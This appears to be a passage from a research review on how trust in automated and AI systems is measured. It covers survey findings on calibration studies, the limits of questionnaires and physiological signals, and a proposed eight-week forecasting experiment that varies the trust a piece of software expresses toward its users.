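Researchers can record eye movements, heart rate and brain activity continuously, without stopping people to ask questions. An operator who trusts an automated monitor has less need to watch it, so frequent glances may be a sign of distrust. Wischnewski and colleagues name only five papers that used such signals to study trust calibration.

An operator may look at a screen for many reasons other than distrust, such as its brightness, boredom or an employer's instruction to check it every minute. There is also some evidence that people look at a system less when they trust its performance, but not when they only approve of its purpose. This makes sense because watching the screen can reveal a malfunction but not who profits from the system's recommendations.

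Heart rate and brain activity are even harder to interpret. A passenger's pulse may rise in a driverless car because she distrusts it, or because it is cornering fast, which she might enjoy. Researchers often compare these signals with questionnaire answers to find out which ones accompany trust, so any faults in the questionnaire affect the results. If the questionnaire doesn't separate competence from motive, a program trained to predict its answers from brain activity won't separate them either.

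### How measurement limited 96 calibration studies

Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that measurement often limited what the 96 papers could show, though they do not count the papers affected. Researchers in these papers most often compared people's trust in a more reliable system with their trust in a less reliable one, and counted higher ratings for the more reliable system as calibration.

Comparing the average trust ratings of two AI systems shows only whether people ranked the systems correctly. Suppose people give an average rating of 6 out of 7 to a system that is right 90% of the time, and 5 to one that is right 60% of the time. The order is correct, but a rating of 5 doesn't correspond to any percentage, so we can't tell whether people trust the weaker system, or even both systems, too much. We also couldn't tell whether a warning label that lowered both ratings by a point had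 brought trust closer to the systems' actual accuracy or further from it.

Eighteen papers instead compared what people did with what they should have done. This can reveal over-reliance and under-reliance directly, but it doesn't show whether trust caused them.

The survey also found that many questionnaires have separate questions on performance, process and purpose, but few papers analysed the answers separately, so researchers rarely distinguish beliefs about a system's motives from beliefs about its performance. Two experiments that did so found results that a single score would have hidden. In Esterwood and Robert's experiment, a robot tried to repair trust after its mistakes, for instance by apologising. This raised people's opinions of its benevolence and integrity but generally not of its ability. In Jensen and colleagues' experiment, people saw a more human-like system as more benevolent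 but relied on it no differently.

### Problems with felt trust and perceived intentions

Felt trust is harder to measure than trust in a system because it is a person's belief about what the system thinks of her. None of the 12 statements in the Jian scale covers this. Guan asked players an open question, and some of their answers showed that they felt distrusted, but players who wrote about something else may have felt the same.

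A good questionnaire would need to distinguish feeling trusted from similar feelings. It could include statements such as "The system relies on my judgement" and "The system expects me to do my part", which match the two beliefs in the Delft model. It would also need statements about whether the system is polite and has praised the user's work. Researchers could test the questionnaire on people who had used a self-service till that is polite but weighs every item. High scores on feeling trusted would suggest that the questionnaire was measuring courtesy instead.

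An AI system's display of trust is just as ambiguous. A nurse whose scheduling program tells her "You decide this one" may think that it trusts her judgement, that it doesn't know the answer, that she has been doing well lately or that its designers wanted it to sound polite. Her reliance alone would not show which of these she believes. The gap Zonca and colleagues found between private and open reliance is hard to interpret for the same reason.

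Participants may also guess what an experiment is about and behave as they think the researchers want. Comparing groups does not solve this problem if some groups get more clues than others. In the larger Delft experiment, for example, only some groups received reports of the robot's trust during the game, which gave them an extra clue to the experiment's purpose. Asking about trust in the middle of a task can also change behavior, since a person who has just rated her trust may start to look for reasons to doubt the system.

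Most experiments also involve little risk, although Lee and See's definition of trust requires that something could go wrong. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 papers, and participants generally faced little personal risk. Only eight of the laboratory studies recruited experts, while at least 29 recruited students. People who watched Scharowski's video of the car and the pedestrian rated the situation's risk at 89 out of 100, but the video was staged and they were in no danger themselves. Their answers show how people judge a car they are watching, and they might treat a car they were sitting in differently.

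Trust is also hard to measure because it changes over time. Scharowski's participants finished in about 11 minutes on average, long enough to form a first impression. Wischnewski and colleagues report that trust develops gradually and that early experiences tend to be decisive. An experiment that lasts one afternoon can't show whether people keep reciprocating a machine's trust once the novelty wears off, or whether an insulting security check still annoys them in the third month.

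Some of the systems in the survey were also fictitious, and in at least one case the researchers only simulated the automated teammate. This gives experimenters exact control over errors but is a particular drawback in research on felt trust, because people may notice that a simulated system shows trust on a fixed schedule, as iCub did. The experiment will then underestimate how they would react to a system that had actually assessed them.

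### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment could ask people to predict sales for eight weeks. Each week they would answer 20 questions about whether sales of a product will rise or fall, and earn 50p for every correct answer. They would give their own answer before seeing the software's. The following week they would learn the results and their own score, so that a message of trust would tell them little new about their ability.

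The researchers would vary the trust that the software shows while keeping its behaviour the same. Every week it would leave five questions entirely to the user and review her answers to five more. The remaining ten questions would measure reliance. Only the reason for this arrangement would differ:

- In the trusting version, the software says it has left five questions to her because it trusts her judgement.
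- In the distrusting version, it says it is reviewing five answers because it doubts her judgement.
- In the neutral version, it says that everyone gets the same arrangement.

In the first two versions, the software would start with a randomly chosen high or low estimate of its user, so the messages would be true. Everyone would have the same freedom and the same number of reviews, so inconvenience couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

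The software's competence would vary independently. Some people would get a program that is right 65% of the time, and others would get one that is right 80% of the time. Half of each program's users would see its record from the start, and the rest would have to learn how accurate it is from the weekly results.

For the ten questions that measure reliance, the software's answer would stand unless the user overrode it. Overriding would be free on some questions and cost 10p on others. If she believes that her own answer is right with probability q, overriding for 10p is worthwhile when:

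50q - 10 > 50(1 - q)

This means she should override when q is above 0.6, compared with 0.5 when overriding is free. A user who still overrides at a cost of 20p should be more than 70% sure that she is right. The cost therefore helps distinguish serious disagreement from a habit of tinkering.

The software would receive her final answer immediately on half of these questions, while her answers to the rest would stay sealed until the experiment ended. This would measure open and private reliance on the same task, whereas the iCub experiment compared two different skills. Each week she would also estimate how many of the 20 questions the software would get right on its own, and how many she would.

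The researchers would tell participants that the study was about sales forecasting, and ask them at the end what they thought it was testing. Only half of the participants would answer weekly questions about how much trust they felt and how much goodwill they perceived, so the researchers could check whether the questions changed behaviour. After eight weeks, all participants could choose whether to keep the software for two more paid weeks, which would be a small test of acceptance.

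The experiment would have to be large. If people's rates of following the software typically vary by about 20 percentage points around the average, a common rule of thumb gives the number needed to detect a difference of 5 points between two versions:

16 × (20 / 5)² = 256 people in each version

That is about 770 people for the three versions, before allowing for dropouts, compared with 25 in each group of the iCub experiment. Testing whether a 5-point effect of trust depends on seeing the software's record would take roughly four times as many people.

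The main comparison is between the trusting and neutral versions:

| What people do with the trusting version | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Follow it more, on visible and sealed answers, without thinking it more accurate | They are repaying its trust |
| Follow it more only when it can see their answers | They are being polite or want to keep its attention |
| Follow it less and think it less accurate, mainly when they can't see its record | They take its trust as a sign of incompetence |
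| Override it more, even at a cost, and expect a higher score for themselves | They take its trust as praise |
| Follow it more and think it both kinder and more accurate | Perceived goodwill makes it seem more competent |

The weekly results would help distinguish some of these explanations. If people take trust as a sign of incompetence, the effect should shrink as they learn how accurate the software is. Politeness might also fade, but at every stage it should affect only the visible answers, not the sealed ones.

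The distrusting version would test whether people react more to being distrusted than to being trusted. If they follow it less than the neutral version but follow the trusting and neutral versions equally, distrust lowers their reliance and trust doesn't raise it. If they follow both the trusting and distrusting versions less than the neutral one, they may dislike software that judges them.
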